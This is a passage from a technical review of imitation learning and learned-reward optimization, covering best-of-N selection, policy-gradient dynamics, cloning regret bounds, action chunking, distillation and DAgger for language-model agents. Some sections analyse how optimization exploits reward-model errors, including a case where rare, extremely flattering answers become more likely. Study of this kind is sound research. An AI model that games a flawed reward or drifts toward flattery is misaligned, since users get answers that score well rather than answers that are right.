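2. Use the scores to estimate λ.
3. Go through the responses in order, accept each with a probability proportional to max{0, r̂ − λ}, and return the first one accepted.

More draws bring the result closer to the χ²-regularized policy instead of pushing it toward the highest-scoring response, so the guarantee does not get worse as N grows. The method needs about R_max/β draws, up to logarithmic factors, while doing the same for the KL-regularized policy can take exp(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10 draws versus 22,000.

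They compared it with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math problems, using answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The figures below give the change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the model, with an uncertainty of about ±1 point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
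| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than no selection. Accuracy rose at small N before it fell, as in the flawed-answer example. With the two largest reward models, the methods did about equally well. The comparison somewhat favors InferenceTimePessimism because it uses the best β for each case but keeps N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A well-chosen N would have avoided at least part of the loss.

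Huang and colleagues suspect that scoring only the final answer, as right or wrong, also hid some of the difference between the methods. If π_ref is right with probability q, a comparator that gives only right answers, in the same proportions as π_ref, gives each of them 1/q times as often as π_ref does. Its maximum and average density ratios are then equal, and in that case best-of-N is already close to optimal. Grading whole proofs might separate the methods more clearly, but they left that for later work.

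### Which errors policy gradient responds to

Best-of-N can return a rare flawed answer as soon as it draws one. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, respond more slowly because they change the policy in small steps that raise its average score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simple case in which each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the output more probable. During training, the logit of output y changes at the rate

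π(y) · [r̂(y) − Ĵ(π)].

The rate at which the logit of y rises is proportional to the policy's probability for y. If the average score is 0.45, the logit of an answer with probability 0.1 and a score of 0.8 rises at a rate of 0.035. For a flawed answer with probability 0.001 and a score of 1, the rate is 0.00055, about 64 times slower. The formula assumes exact gradients that take every output into account, so rare sampling does not cause this difference.

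Shang and colleagues prove that if r̂ and r* differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, training on either one gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. The probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. In their formula, with errors and features of size at most 1, the two policies are guaranteed to stay within 0.1 of each other up to time 1 only if the affected outputs have a total probability below about 0.00001. If that probability is 0.001, the guarantee lasts until about time 0.5. Longer training may still favor the flawed outputs.

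Rare errors can also spread faster in a real network because outputs share features. The general version of the formula adds a contribution from every other output, which depends on how similar the two outputs' features are. If mildly flattering answers are common and score well, making them more likely can also make extremely flattering answers more likely, even if those were very rare at first.

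The same analysis shows that reward errors can be harmful, benign or beneficial. A high score for a bad answer is harmful because training teaches the policy to give that answer. A middling score can also do harm if the bad answer is common, because the policy may settle on it for a long time before moving to something better. Errors are usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average reward, since training then makes the answer less likely.

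Scoring an answer too low can help if the answer is mediocre and more common than the best one. Shang and colleagues give an example where the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. With correct scores, the policy soon puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer. Training then almost stops, because the gradient shrinks as one answer takes over. If the mediocre answer instead has a score of −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. The time this saves grows without limit as the initial probability of the best answer approaches zero. Of the three sources of regret, the optimizer's shortfall stays positive for a long time under correct scores. The wrong score removes this shortfall and adds no regret, because neither the comparator nor the trained policy gives the mediocre answer.

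They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When the model was much more likely to follow the easier instruction from the start, giving half the reward for each instruction could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both.

### Ranking accuracy is a weak guide

Developers mostly judge reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. Ranking accuracy may reveal little about the results of optimization. In the flawed-answer example, the reward model was 99.8% accurate, but best-of-1,000 had an average true reward of 0.33. A different reward model, used with the flawed answers removed, might score the better half of the answers correctly but scramble the order of the worse half. It would get half the pairs within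 the worse half wrong, which is one pair in eight overall, so its accuracy would be 87.5%. Best-of-1,000 with this model has an average true reward of 0.90.

Shang and colleagues tested how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the results of training with it. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured improvement with a separate reward model, which they treated as the truth. Accuracy correlated only weakly with improvement. A version of accuracy that ignores a mistake if the wrongly favored answer still scores below the policy's average usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations remained below 0.4 (1 would mean identical rankings), and some were negative. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable answers did not consistently help, so errors on rare answers were probably not the main reason for the weak correlation.

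Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested, but judges that gave only a verdict trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the highest ratings were 961 for the policy trained on verdicts alone and 803 for the one trained on reasoned verdicts. The reasoning may not have caused this difference, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The large judge that rated the policies also gave only verdicts and may have shared some preferences with the verdict-only judges. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

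## 2024 to 2026: the quadratic bound revised

Most regret bounds for learned rewards take T = 1, so they don't depend on the horizon. For policies that act many times in an episode, T²ε was still the usual guarantee for cloning until 2024, when Foster and colleagues showed that cloning often needs far fewer demonstrations than that bound suggests. Rajaraman and colleagues had already proved this for experts that follow a linear rule. The new result covers any policy class, including neural networks, and uses a loss function that developers already use. It is stated in terms of R, the largest total reward an episode can give, so R = T if each step gives up to 1, and R = 1 if only success at the end is rewarded.

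### Log loss and whole trajectories

The loss function is the *log loss*, which adds up log(1/π(a|s)) over every recorded state s and expert action a. A step adds about 0.1 if the policy's probability for the expert's action is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability under a policy π is

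P_π(trajectory) = P(s_1) · Π π(a_t|s_t) · P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t), with the product running over the steps.

Only the factors π(a_t|s_t) in a trajectory's probability depend on the policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss is the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate. The learner can find it without knowing how the environment works.

Maximum likelihood comes with a standard guarantee in terms of *squared Hellinger distance*, which for two distributions P and Q over trajectories is

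D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P − √Q)².

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Suppose the learner chooses from a class Π of |Π| policies that includes the expert's, and has n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's is then at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues proved that

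J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R · D²,

and T does not appear anywhere in this bound.

The proof uses the probability ρ that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. As in Syed and Schapire's proof, the learner can lose reward only in those episodes, and at most R in each, so its regret is at most Rρ.

ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. In an episode without disagreement, every action is the expert's, so the probability of that episode is a product of the same factors in both cases. The per-step rates ε and ε_π can be very different, as in Kääriäinen's label sequence, where they were 0.001 and 0.047. Over whole episodes there is no such gap, so there is no covariate shift to correct.

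It remains to relate ρ to D². Sort all trajectories into those with a disagreement and those without. Merging outcomes into groups can only reduce the squared Hellinger distance. The expert never produces a trajectory with a disagreement, while the learner does so with probability ρ, so

D² ≥ (1 − √(1 − ρ))² + ρ = 2 − 2√(1 − ρ) ≥ ρ.

The regret is therefore at most R·D². Foster and colleagues use a looser constant in this step, which produces their factor of 4. The square matters because D² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A similar bound using the more familiar total variation distance would be trivial to prove, but that distance generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

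### Why the old theorem still holds

Since ρ is at most Tε, the regret with rewards of up to 1 per step is at most Tρ ≤ T²ε. The loss is thus linear in the error per trajectory and quadratic in the error per step. Two learners with the same ε can have very different values of ρ, as in these examples with T = 100:

| | One disagreement in 10% of episodes | Disagreement at every step in 0.1% of episodes |
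|---|---|---|
| Per-step rate ε | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Trajectory error ρ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Old bound T²ε | 10 | 10 |
| New bound Tρ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Demonstrations before a disagreement is likely to show | about 10 | about 1,000 |

The older analysis of cloning combined two inequalities. A learner that fits n demonstrations has an ε of at most about log|Π|/n, and its loss is at most T²ε. Each inequality is tight for some tasks, but they are not tight together. After 1,000 demonstrations, ε can be as high as 0.001 only if the disagreements are bunched into a few episodes, because a learner that disagreed once in every tenth episode would have contradicted the data long before. But the loss can be as high as T²ε only if the disagreements are spread out. Working with ρ avoids assuming both at once, and the result is a regret of at most

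8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

### What the new bound requires

The learner's policy class Π must contain the expert's policy, and log|Π| must not grow with the horizon T. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11,000. If the same network acts at every step, log|Π| doesn't depend on T. If each step has its own network, log|Π| is T times as large, and with rewards at every step the loss again grows with T². Rajaraman and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in this setting. Nearly all practical systems share weights across steps, but the bound is still very loose for them. Even for this tiny network, it guarantees a loss below R only after about 89,000 demonstrations.

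Under the same conditions, querying the expert does not help in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times T/n. A single wrong action in that task reduces the total reward by at most 1, so mistakes are easy to recover from. DAgger keeps its advantage when each step has a separate policy.

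Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In a two-step task, the expert's first action might follow a very complicated random rule, while a simple second action repairs any mistake in the first. A cloning learner has to learn the complicated rule, but DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the repair from a few episodes.

If the expert acts partly at random, the regret falls only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In that case, with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss can grow with T², where T is the number of steps, even when the policy uses the same weights at every step. The number needed grows linearly with T if no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a constant.

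Training on a count of disagreements instead of log loss also gives a bound without the extra factor of T if the learner matches every recorded action. If training leaves a small error, the extra factor can return. With log loss, a similar error adds only about R times its size. Measuring misspecification per step also brings back the factor of T.

The guarantee also assumes that the environment works the same way in training and in use. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, drop this assumption but let the learner stop partway through an episode. The learner has full demonstrations from the old environment, but only the expert's states, not its actions, from the new one. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other fitting policies would act differently. The amount of data required again does not depend separately on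 T when the steps share weights. Their guarantee covers only costs before the stop, so it would exclude, for example, what happens to a car after the learner stops driving it on a motorway.

### Testing the dependence on the horizon

Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 in Walker2d and in the Atari game BeamRider. The experts were neural networks, and the learners had the same architecture with fresh random weights, so the expert was realizable. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because a longer BeamRider episode gives the learner more examples of the same rule. The team rescaled rewards so that the expert's total was about 1 at every horizon. Flat regret therefore means that the learner lost a constant share of the reward, and that its loss in unscaled reward grew roughly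 in proportion to the horizon.

In their language task, by contrast, regret rose with the number of symbols to be generated. A small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer learned from its outputs. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert's rule becoming more complex as the strings get longer, so that log|Π| grows even though the steps share weights. In support, they found that a rough measure of network complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, also rose with the horizon. In a simple driving game, both regret and this measure rose only slightly. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the flat curves may not carry over to tasks that get harder as episodes get longer.

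### Continuous actions

The theorem depends on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly in most episodes. That is possible for a game controller with nine buttons, but not for a steering angle. A learner that estimates a smooth steering curve from n examples may come within about 1/n of the right angle without ever matching it. Its disagreement rate is then 1, D² is at its maximum, and neither the old bound nor the new one is informative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measure the distance between the learner's actions and the expert's, and count costs. By their argument, the theorem cannot explain the flat Walker2d curve either, since the recorded expert there took one exact, continuous action in each state, which makes BeamRider the cleaner test.

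Small action errors can provably grow exponentially, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system settles on its own without control. In the tasks used for the proof, any smooth, deterministic learner performs worse than the expert by at least a constant times 1.05^T multiplied by the action error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can change. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200.

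A simplified version of their construction has a state with two numbers, x and y. The expert always keeps x at zero, so the demonstrations contain no other value of x. The learner faces one of two systems and cannot tell which. Without a correction, each step multiplies an error in x by 1.4 in one system and by −0.9 in the other. A learner whose correction is k times x changes these multipliers to 1.4 + k and −0.9 + k. They are 2.3 apart, so at least one of them is always 1.15 or more in absolute value. With k = −0.25, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 100 steps.

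Both systems would be stable if the learner did nothing. In the first system, y pushes x back toward zero. But both experts cancel the effect of y on x, so a learner that copies them removes the link that kept the first system stable. Each expert has the right correction for its own system, but the demonstrations never show it. The full construction also makes the expert's actions hard to learn precisely, so some initial error is unavoidable.

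Plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread widely enough around its usual path, for instance by random noise. A learner that knows how the system responds can also avoid it by using only policies that keep the system stable. The proof fails for policies that change abruptly, use past observations, or add randomness that varies with the state. In systems that are unstable without control, however, the error can double at every step with any kind of policy. Simchowitz and colleagues ran several methods on one of their difficult stable systems for 30 steps. A standard network trained on squared error compounded its mistakes badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time. But applying no control at all eventually kept the error lower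 than any learned policy did.

### Does action chunking work by reducing compounding?

Most modern robot policies use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before taking another. A common explanation for its success is that making fewer decisions per episode gives errors fewer chances to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so it should gain nothing if chunking works by reducing the number of decisions.

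The following success rates, in percent, come from simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Libero-90 is a set of 90 household manipulation tasks, and the other two are harder precision tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

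The fixed delay did better than chunking on Libero-90, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main reason for the gain there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that chunking reduces compounding by relying on older observations. An observation from ten steps ago predates the errors of the last ten steps, so it is usually closer to the training data. They prove that, in smooth deterministic systems, the error of an ordinary policy can grow as 2^T, while chunks and delays of k steps both limit it to the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). For k = 10, that is growth of 27% per step instead of 100%. The bound holds only if the policy predicts the expert's actions well several steps ahead, and it is still far too large to guarantee success over 100 steps.

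On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only about half the gain from chunking. Choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of the rest, and matched or beat chunking in three tasks on a real robot arm. Lazzati and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, since a chunking policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations. They also found that delays alone could not replace chunking when the robot made 50 to 60 decisions a second.

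Human demonstrators base their actions on more than the current image. In one Libero task, the person pauses for several steps after gripping a drawer handle. A policy given only the current image has no record of how long it has been waiting, so it may move too early or not at all. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, consider this the main reason for chunking. They trained policies that took two frames as input and carried out between 1 and 15 actions before the next observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number of actions worked best in all four simulated tasks. With a scripted expert that used only the information available to the policy, a new observation after every action worked best. Adding pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script in a furniture-assembly task made longer action sequences useful again.

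They then tried to reduce compounding directly in the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations from the simple script, policies did best when they carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding mattered. From 200 demonstrations upward, more data changed the best number of actions only slightly, as did three rounds of expert corrections on the policy's own failures, using HG-DAgger. A longer memory changed it much more. When trained on human demonstrations, policies that saw 16 or 20 past frames did best when they looked again after every one or two actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with pauses, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

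The two groups disagree about how much compounding matters. On Libero, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between the gain from chunking and how much a demonstrator's actions depended on the past. But they had only 50 demonstrations per task. Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more, and saw a clear effect of compounding only with 100. The difference in the amount of data could explain much of the disagreement.

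### An expert that makes mistakes

Foster and colleagues assume that the demonstrations show the behavior the learner should match. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert that makes random mistakes. At each step, the expert takes the right action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner's regret is relative to the clean expert, which makes no mistakes, and total reward is again at most R.

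If the learner has only stored demonstrations, the guaranteed number it needs rises by a factor of about

(1 − η)^−(T+2),

and in the worst case no offline method can avoid exponential growth. This holds even if the clean expert is deterministic and the learner knows η and the noise distribution. For η = 0.05, the factor is about 187 for T = 100 and 1.5 × 10^11 for T = 500.

This is because the expert's own mistakes lead it away from the states the learner needs to see. Suppose one wrong action changes every later state in the episode. At η = 0.05, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no mistake, so the learner sees the final states of a mistake-free episode about once in 170 demonstrations. If η is well below 1/T, most demonstrations contain no mistakes and the factor is small.

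Querying the same noisy expert on the learner's own states avoids this problem. The expert's mistakes then affect only its advice, while the learner's actions determine which state comes next. One bad piece of advice does not ruin the rest of the episode, and a learner that hears the right answer 95% of the time can work out what it is. To bring the squared Hellinger distance down to d, Sriraman and colleagues' method needs on the order of

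T² · log|Π| / (d²(1 − η)²)

rounds. At T = 100, the T² in this formula is 10,000, which is larger than 187, so the general result does not by itself favor interaction at that length. At T = 500 it is 250,000, far below 1.5 × 10^11. For a deterministic expert whose mistakes are not too frequent and are spread over many actions, a second method removes the separate dependence on T, and the noise then adds a factor of only about 1.1 at η = 0.05. This method does not need to know the noise.

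### On-policy distillation

Language-model developers already use a form of interactive imitation, called *on-policy distillation*, to train a student model from a teacher model:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens, given the text so far.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others.
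4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

On-policy distillation usually minimizes the *reverse KL divergence*, which is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token's score is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. As in DAgger, the states come from the student, but the teacher scores the student's action instead of supplying its own. Every token gets a score, so the feedback is much denser than a single score for the finished answer.

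Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses is behavior cloning with log loss, so under the conditions of the 2024 theorem, distillation should have no general advantage over it. Sriraman and colleagues suggest teacher noise as one reason distillation often does better in practice. They trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a noiseless teacher, cloning learned fastest. They then made the teacher err with probability 0.2 at each token and produce only random tokens after its first error. At that rate, only about one demonstration in 800 would be error-free even over 30 tokens. Cloning and standard distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. The version of distillation suggested by their theory reached perfect accuracy. It accounts for noise in the teacher's advice and has the student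 always write its most probable token during training, as it would in use.

They also trained a 270-million-parameter student on school mathematics, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher. Here the interactive methods beat cloning even with ordinary teacher outputs. Noise alone does not explain this result, but the student was much smaller than the teacher and may have been unable to represent the teacher's policy. When they made the teacher's output so random that its accuracy fell to zero, only the reverse-KL version of their method learned anything useful.

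### DAgger for language-model agents

A software agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns, so one early wrong edit can put it in a situation that no teacher demonstration contains. On-policy distillation covers such situations, but a weak student may make mistakes so early that most of the teacher's feedback is on attempts that are unlikely to succeed. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

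Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, apply DAgger turn by turn, with the teacher taking a smaller share of the turns as training proceeds. In a second version, the teacher takes over at a random turn and finishes each task, as in AggreVaTe, but the student still learns from the teacher's actions rather than from estimated costs.

They trained students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 2,338 software tasks, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher. They then tested the students on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent's fix for a real programming issue has to pass the project's tests. They left out the other 34 tasks because those did not run in their setup.

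| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style students beat on-policy distillation, the best of the earlier methods, by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 tasks. A gap of that size could arise by chance in a single comparison, although the ranking was the same for both students. On 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, the smaller student led by 1 point and the larger by 3. The reinforcement-learning result is harder to compare because its training used only 293 tasks.

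These gains are compatible with the 2024 theorem because a 4-billion-parameter student probably cannot reproduce a 30-billion-parameter teacher exactly. The teacher also makes mistakes, so the noisy-expert result may apply. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Li and colleagues also looked for covariate shift directly. They let the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and measured its reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the situations it reached itself. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126. With both interactive versions, it stayed near 0.10 and ended about 20% lower than with fine-tuning. On-policy distillation was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 training samples, when both interactive versions were already close to 0.10. The late rise under fine-tuning could mean that the student was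 drifting into situations the teacher's demonstrations did not cover, but ordinary overfitting could also cause it. Comparing the divergence in situations the teacher reached would help to distinguish the two explanations.

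## Refitting a learned reward on the current policy's outputs

A developer can run a loop like DAgger's with a reward model by tuning the chatbot, having people judge the tuned chatbot's answers, refitting the reward model on all the judgments so far, and tuning again. DAgger's no-regret argument also applies to this loop, but it controls only one of the two reward errors that cause regret. Performance below is measured as reward, except in the work on dynamics models, which uses costs.

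### What the no-regret argument gives

Let r̂_i be the reward model in round i and π_i the policy tuned on it. People grade a sample of π_i's responses, so the loss of any reward model r in that round is

ℓ_i(r) = E[(r(y) − r*(y))²], with y drawn from π_i.

The reward model influences which responses it will be tested on, because tuning favors the responses it scores highly. As in DAgger, the no-regret guarantee still holds. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single reward model in the class over N rounds, and γ_N the learner's online regret. Then

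(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(r̂_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

An average error cannot exceed the root mean squared error, so the average overrating of the current policy's outputs is at most √(ε_N + γ_N). If ε_N + γ_N is 0.0025, the policies score at most 0.05 above their true rewards on average. Refitting removes the coverage coefficient C(π̂), which made the bound for a reward model trained only once, √C(π̂) · ε_RM, grow as the policy moved away from π_ref.

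In the example of the chatbot with one flawed answer in a thousand, a sample of 100 responses from π_ref has only about a 10% chance of containing a flawed answer, whereas 100 outputs of best-of-1,000 would include about 63. Once people have graded those at 0, the next reward model's training data will contain plenty of evidence against them.

This argument assumes that people give numerical grades. Preference labels are weaker if both responses in each pair come from the current policy, because the reward model could then overrate all of that policy's outputs equally and still predict every choice. Comparing each new response with one from π_ref avoids this problem by giving the scores a common reference point.

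### A better response that the policy never gives

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B. A has a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores it at 0.5. B has a true reward of 1, but the reward model scores it at 0.2. A policy that maximizes the score always gives A. People also grade A at 0.5, so refitting changes nothing. The measured error is zero in every round and the reward learner has no online regret, but the policy's regret against a comparator that gives B stays at 0.5. In the three-term split of regret, the underrating is 0.8, the shortfall is −0.3 and the overrating is 0.

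Refitting corrects scores that are too high, because the policy gives those responses and people then grade them. But it can miss scores that are too low, because the policy avoids those responses and nobody grades them.

Suppose the policy gives response A and never gives the better response B. An expert asked for the right response would name B. DAgger's proof relies on such labels, because it compares the expert's action with the learner's in states that the learner reaches. A grade for A contains no information about B. AggreVaTe also learns from numbers, but it tries actions other than the policy's own, so it would eventually try B. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only the student's own tokens, but a probability of 0.05 for A implies that most of the teacher's probability is on other outputs.

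Real chatbots answer partly at random, so they can still produce a better answer that the reward model underrates. If π_ref gives A and B equally often and tuning uses a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the tuned policy still gives B about 5% of the time, and people soon discover that B is better. At β = 0.02, B appears about once in 3 million responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how, in practice, errors in the reward model become difficult to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives.

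Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that a KL penalty limits the problem in principle. They take the comparator to be the best policy under the penalized objective, and show that any candidate policy π covers it with a coefficient of at most

1 + κ · (π's regret on the penalized objective) / β,

where κ grows roughly like exp(2R/β) and R is the highest possible reward. A policy that is nearly as good as the comparator therefore also produces the comparator's responses fairly often. For R = 1 and a regret of 0.1, the bound is about 1.9 at β = 1 but nearly 500 million at β = 0.1, so it is useful only with a strong penalty. Without any penalty there is no such limit, because a policy can always give a slightly inferior response and never produce the best one.

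### Exploration data for learned dynamics models

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) had addressed the same problem for learned dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. A program uses the model to compute a policy with a low predicted cost, then runs that policy on the real system. A model fitted to a fixed batch of data may greatly underestimate the cost of states rare in the batch, and the computed policy then leads the system into those states.

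Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1 and an episode has a constant chance of ending at each step, with an average length of L. (Ross and Bagnell discount later costs instead, which is mathematically equivalent.) Let e be the model's error for a given state and action, measured as the L1 distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next state. A policy's predicted cost differs from its real cost by at most L(L − 1)/2 times the average of e over the states and actions that the policy reaches. Applying this to both the learned policy π̂ and the comparator π* gives

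J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ ε_opt + ½L(L − 1) · (E_π̂[e] + E_π*[e]),

where ε_opt is how much more π̂ costs than π* according to the model. With a fixed batch, each average is at most the measured error times a uniform coverage coefficient, one for π̂ and one for π*. Ross and Bagnell call the coefficient for π̂ the major drawback of batch training, since nobody knows in advance which policy will result. They consider the one for π* inevitable, because no method can hope to match a policy that spends most of its time where the data rarely go.

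Their version of DAgger removes the coefficient for π̂. In each round, half the new data come from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution ν, such as an expert's flights. The program then refits the model to all the data so far. Let C_π* be the uniform coverage coefficient of π* relative to ν. Since C_π* is at least 1,

E_π̂[e] + E_π*[e] ≤ C_π* · (E_π̂[e] + E_ν[e]) = 2C_π* · E_mix[e],

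where E_mix averages over the half-and-half mixture. Averaging over the rounds and applying the no-regret guarantee gives their theorem for the best policy in the sequence:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + ε_opt + C_π* · L(L − 1) · (ε_model + γ_N).

Here ε_opt is averaged over the rounds, and ε_model is the error of the best single model on the combined training distribution. The bound still grows with the square of the episode length, because one wrong prediction can distort the predicted cost of every later step.

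The same steps work for a reward model with T = 1, and give

regret ≤ shortfall + 2C_π* · E_mix[|r̂ − r*|].

Suppose the exploration distribution gives response B one time in ten. B makes up 5% of the new data, the measured error is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 instead of zero, and C_π* is 10. The bound is −0.3 + 2 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.5, which equals the actual regret. Once people grade B, refitting raises its score to 1 and the policy switches to it. For a chatbot, π_ref is the obvious source of exploration data, but C_π* may be very large if π_ref rarely writes the best answers. The χ² penalty's guarantee depends on π_ref in the same way, but the penalty needs no new labels.

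Ross and Bagnell consider the even split important because, if no model in the class fits all the data and exploration data are a small part of the total, the best fit may be accurate on the learned policies' data but poor on the exploration data. They tested their method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, both in hovering and in a maneuver where it circles with its nose pointing inward. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which used expert data in the first round only, improved at first and then leveled off. Ross and Bagnell's method did better than batch training with all three exploration distributions they tried, and in hovering it eventually outperformed the expert.

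### Refitting a reward to separate expert from learner

Imitation learning already has a suitable exploration distribution, because the expert is the comparator. *Adversarial imitation* uses the expert's recordings in every round to refit a reward function:

1. Run the current policy in the environment.
2. From a fixed class, pick the reward function f under which the expert's recordings most outscore the policy's episodes.
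3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn more under f, or under the average of the rewards so far.
4. Repeat until no reward function in the class separates the two by much.

The best-known version is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's.

Write J(π, f) for the total reward of π under f. Training looks for a policy that makes

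max over f of [J(π*, f) − J(π, f)]

small. If the class contains the true reward r*, the policy's regret is one of the differences in this maximum, so it cannot be larger. The reward function therefore need not be accurate, as long as it reveals any shortcoming that r* would reveal. If the recordings show the expert giving response B, a policy that gives A cannot hide its regret, because the reward function can simply score B above A.

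This also removes one factor of T. If each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, the maximum is at most TΔ, where Δ is the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over states and actions, averaged over the episode. When analyzing cloning, we have to assume the worst about every step after a mistake, but here the learner's own episodes include those steps. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) likewise explain that a learner that trains on its own episodes does not end up in states it has not met before. As with DAgger, however, the linear bound is useful only if training makes Δ small, which may be harder when T is large.

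*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the two bounds for an average episode length of L and rewards of up to 1 per step:

L² · √(ε_BC/2) for cloning, and L · √(2ε_GAIL) for GAIL.

Dividing one bound by the other does not show how much GAIL gains, because their errors measure different things. ε_BC is the average KL divergence between the expert's and learner's action probabilities on the expert's states, while ε_GAIL is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure, between the expert's and learner's distributions over states and actions. A learner could easily have a small ε_BC and a much larger ε_GAIL.

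There must also be enough demonstrations to show where the expert goes. According to Liu and colleagues, adversarial imitation needs about ST²/x² samples to keep its loss below x on a task with S states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its loss with N demonstrations is then about T√(S/N), compared with ST²/N for cloning. If S = T = 100 and there are 10,000 demonstrations, the loss is 100 for cloning, which is the entire reward, and 10 for adversarial imitation. With 100 million demonstrations, it is 0.01 for cloning and 0.1 for adversarial imitation. Adversarial imitation therefore has a better guarantee than cloning when demonstrations are scarce, but a worse one when they are plentiful.

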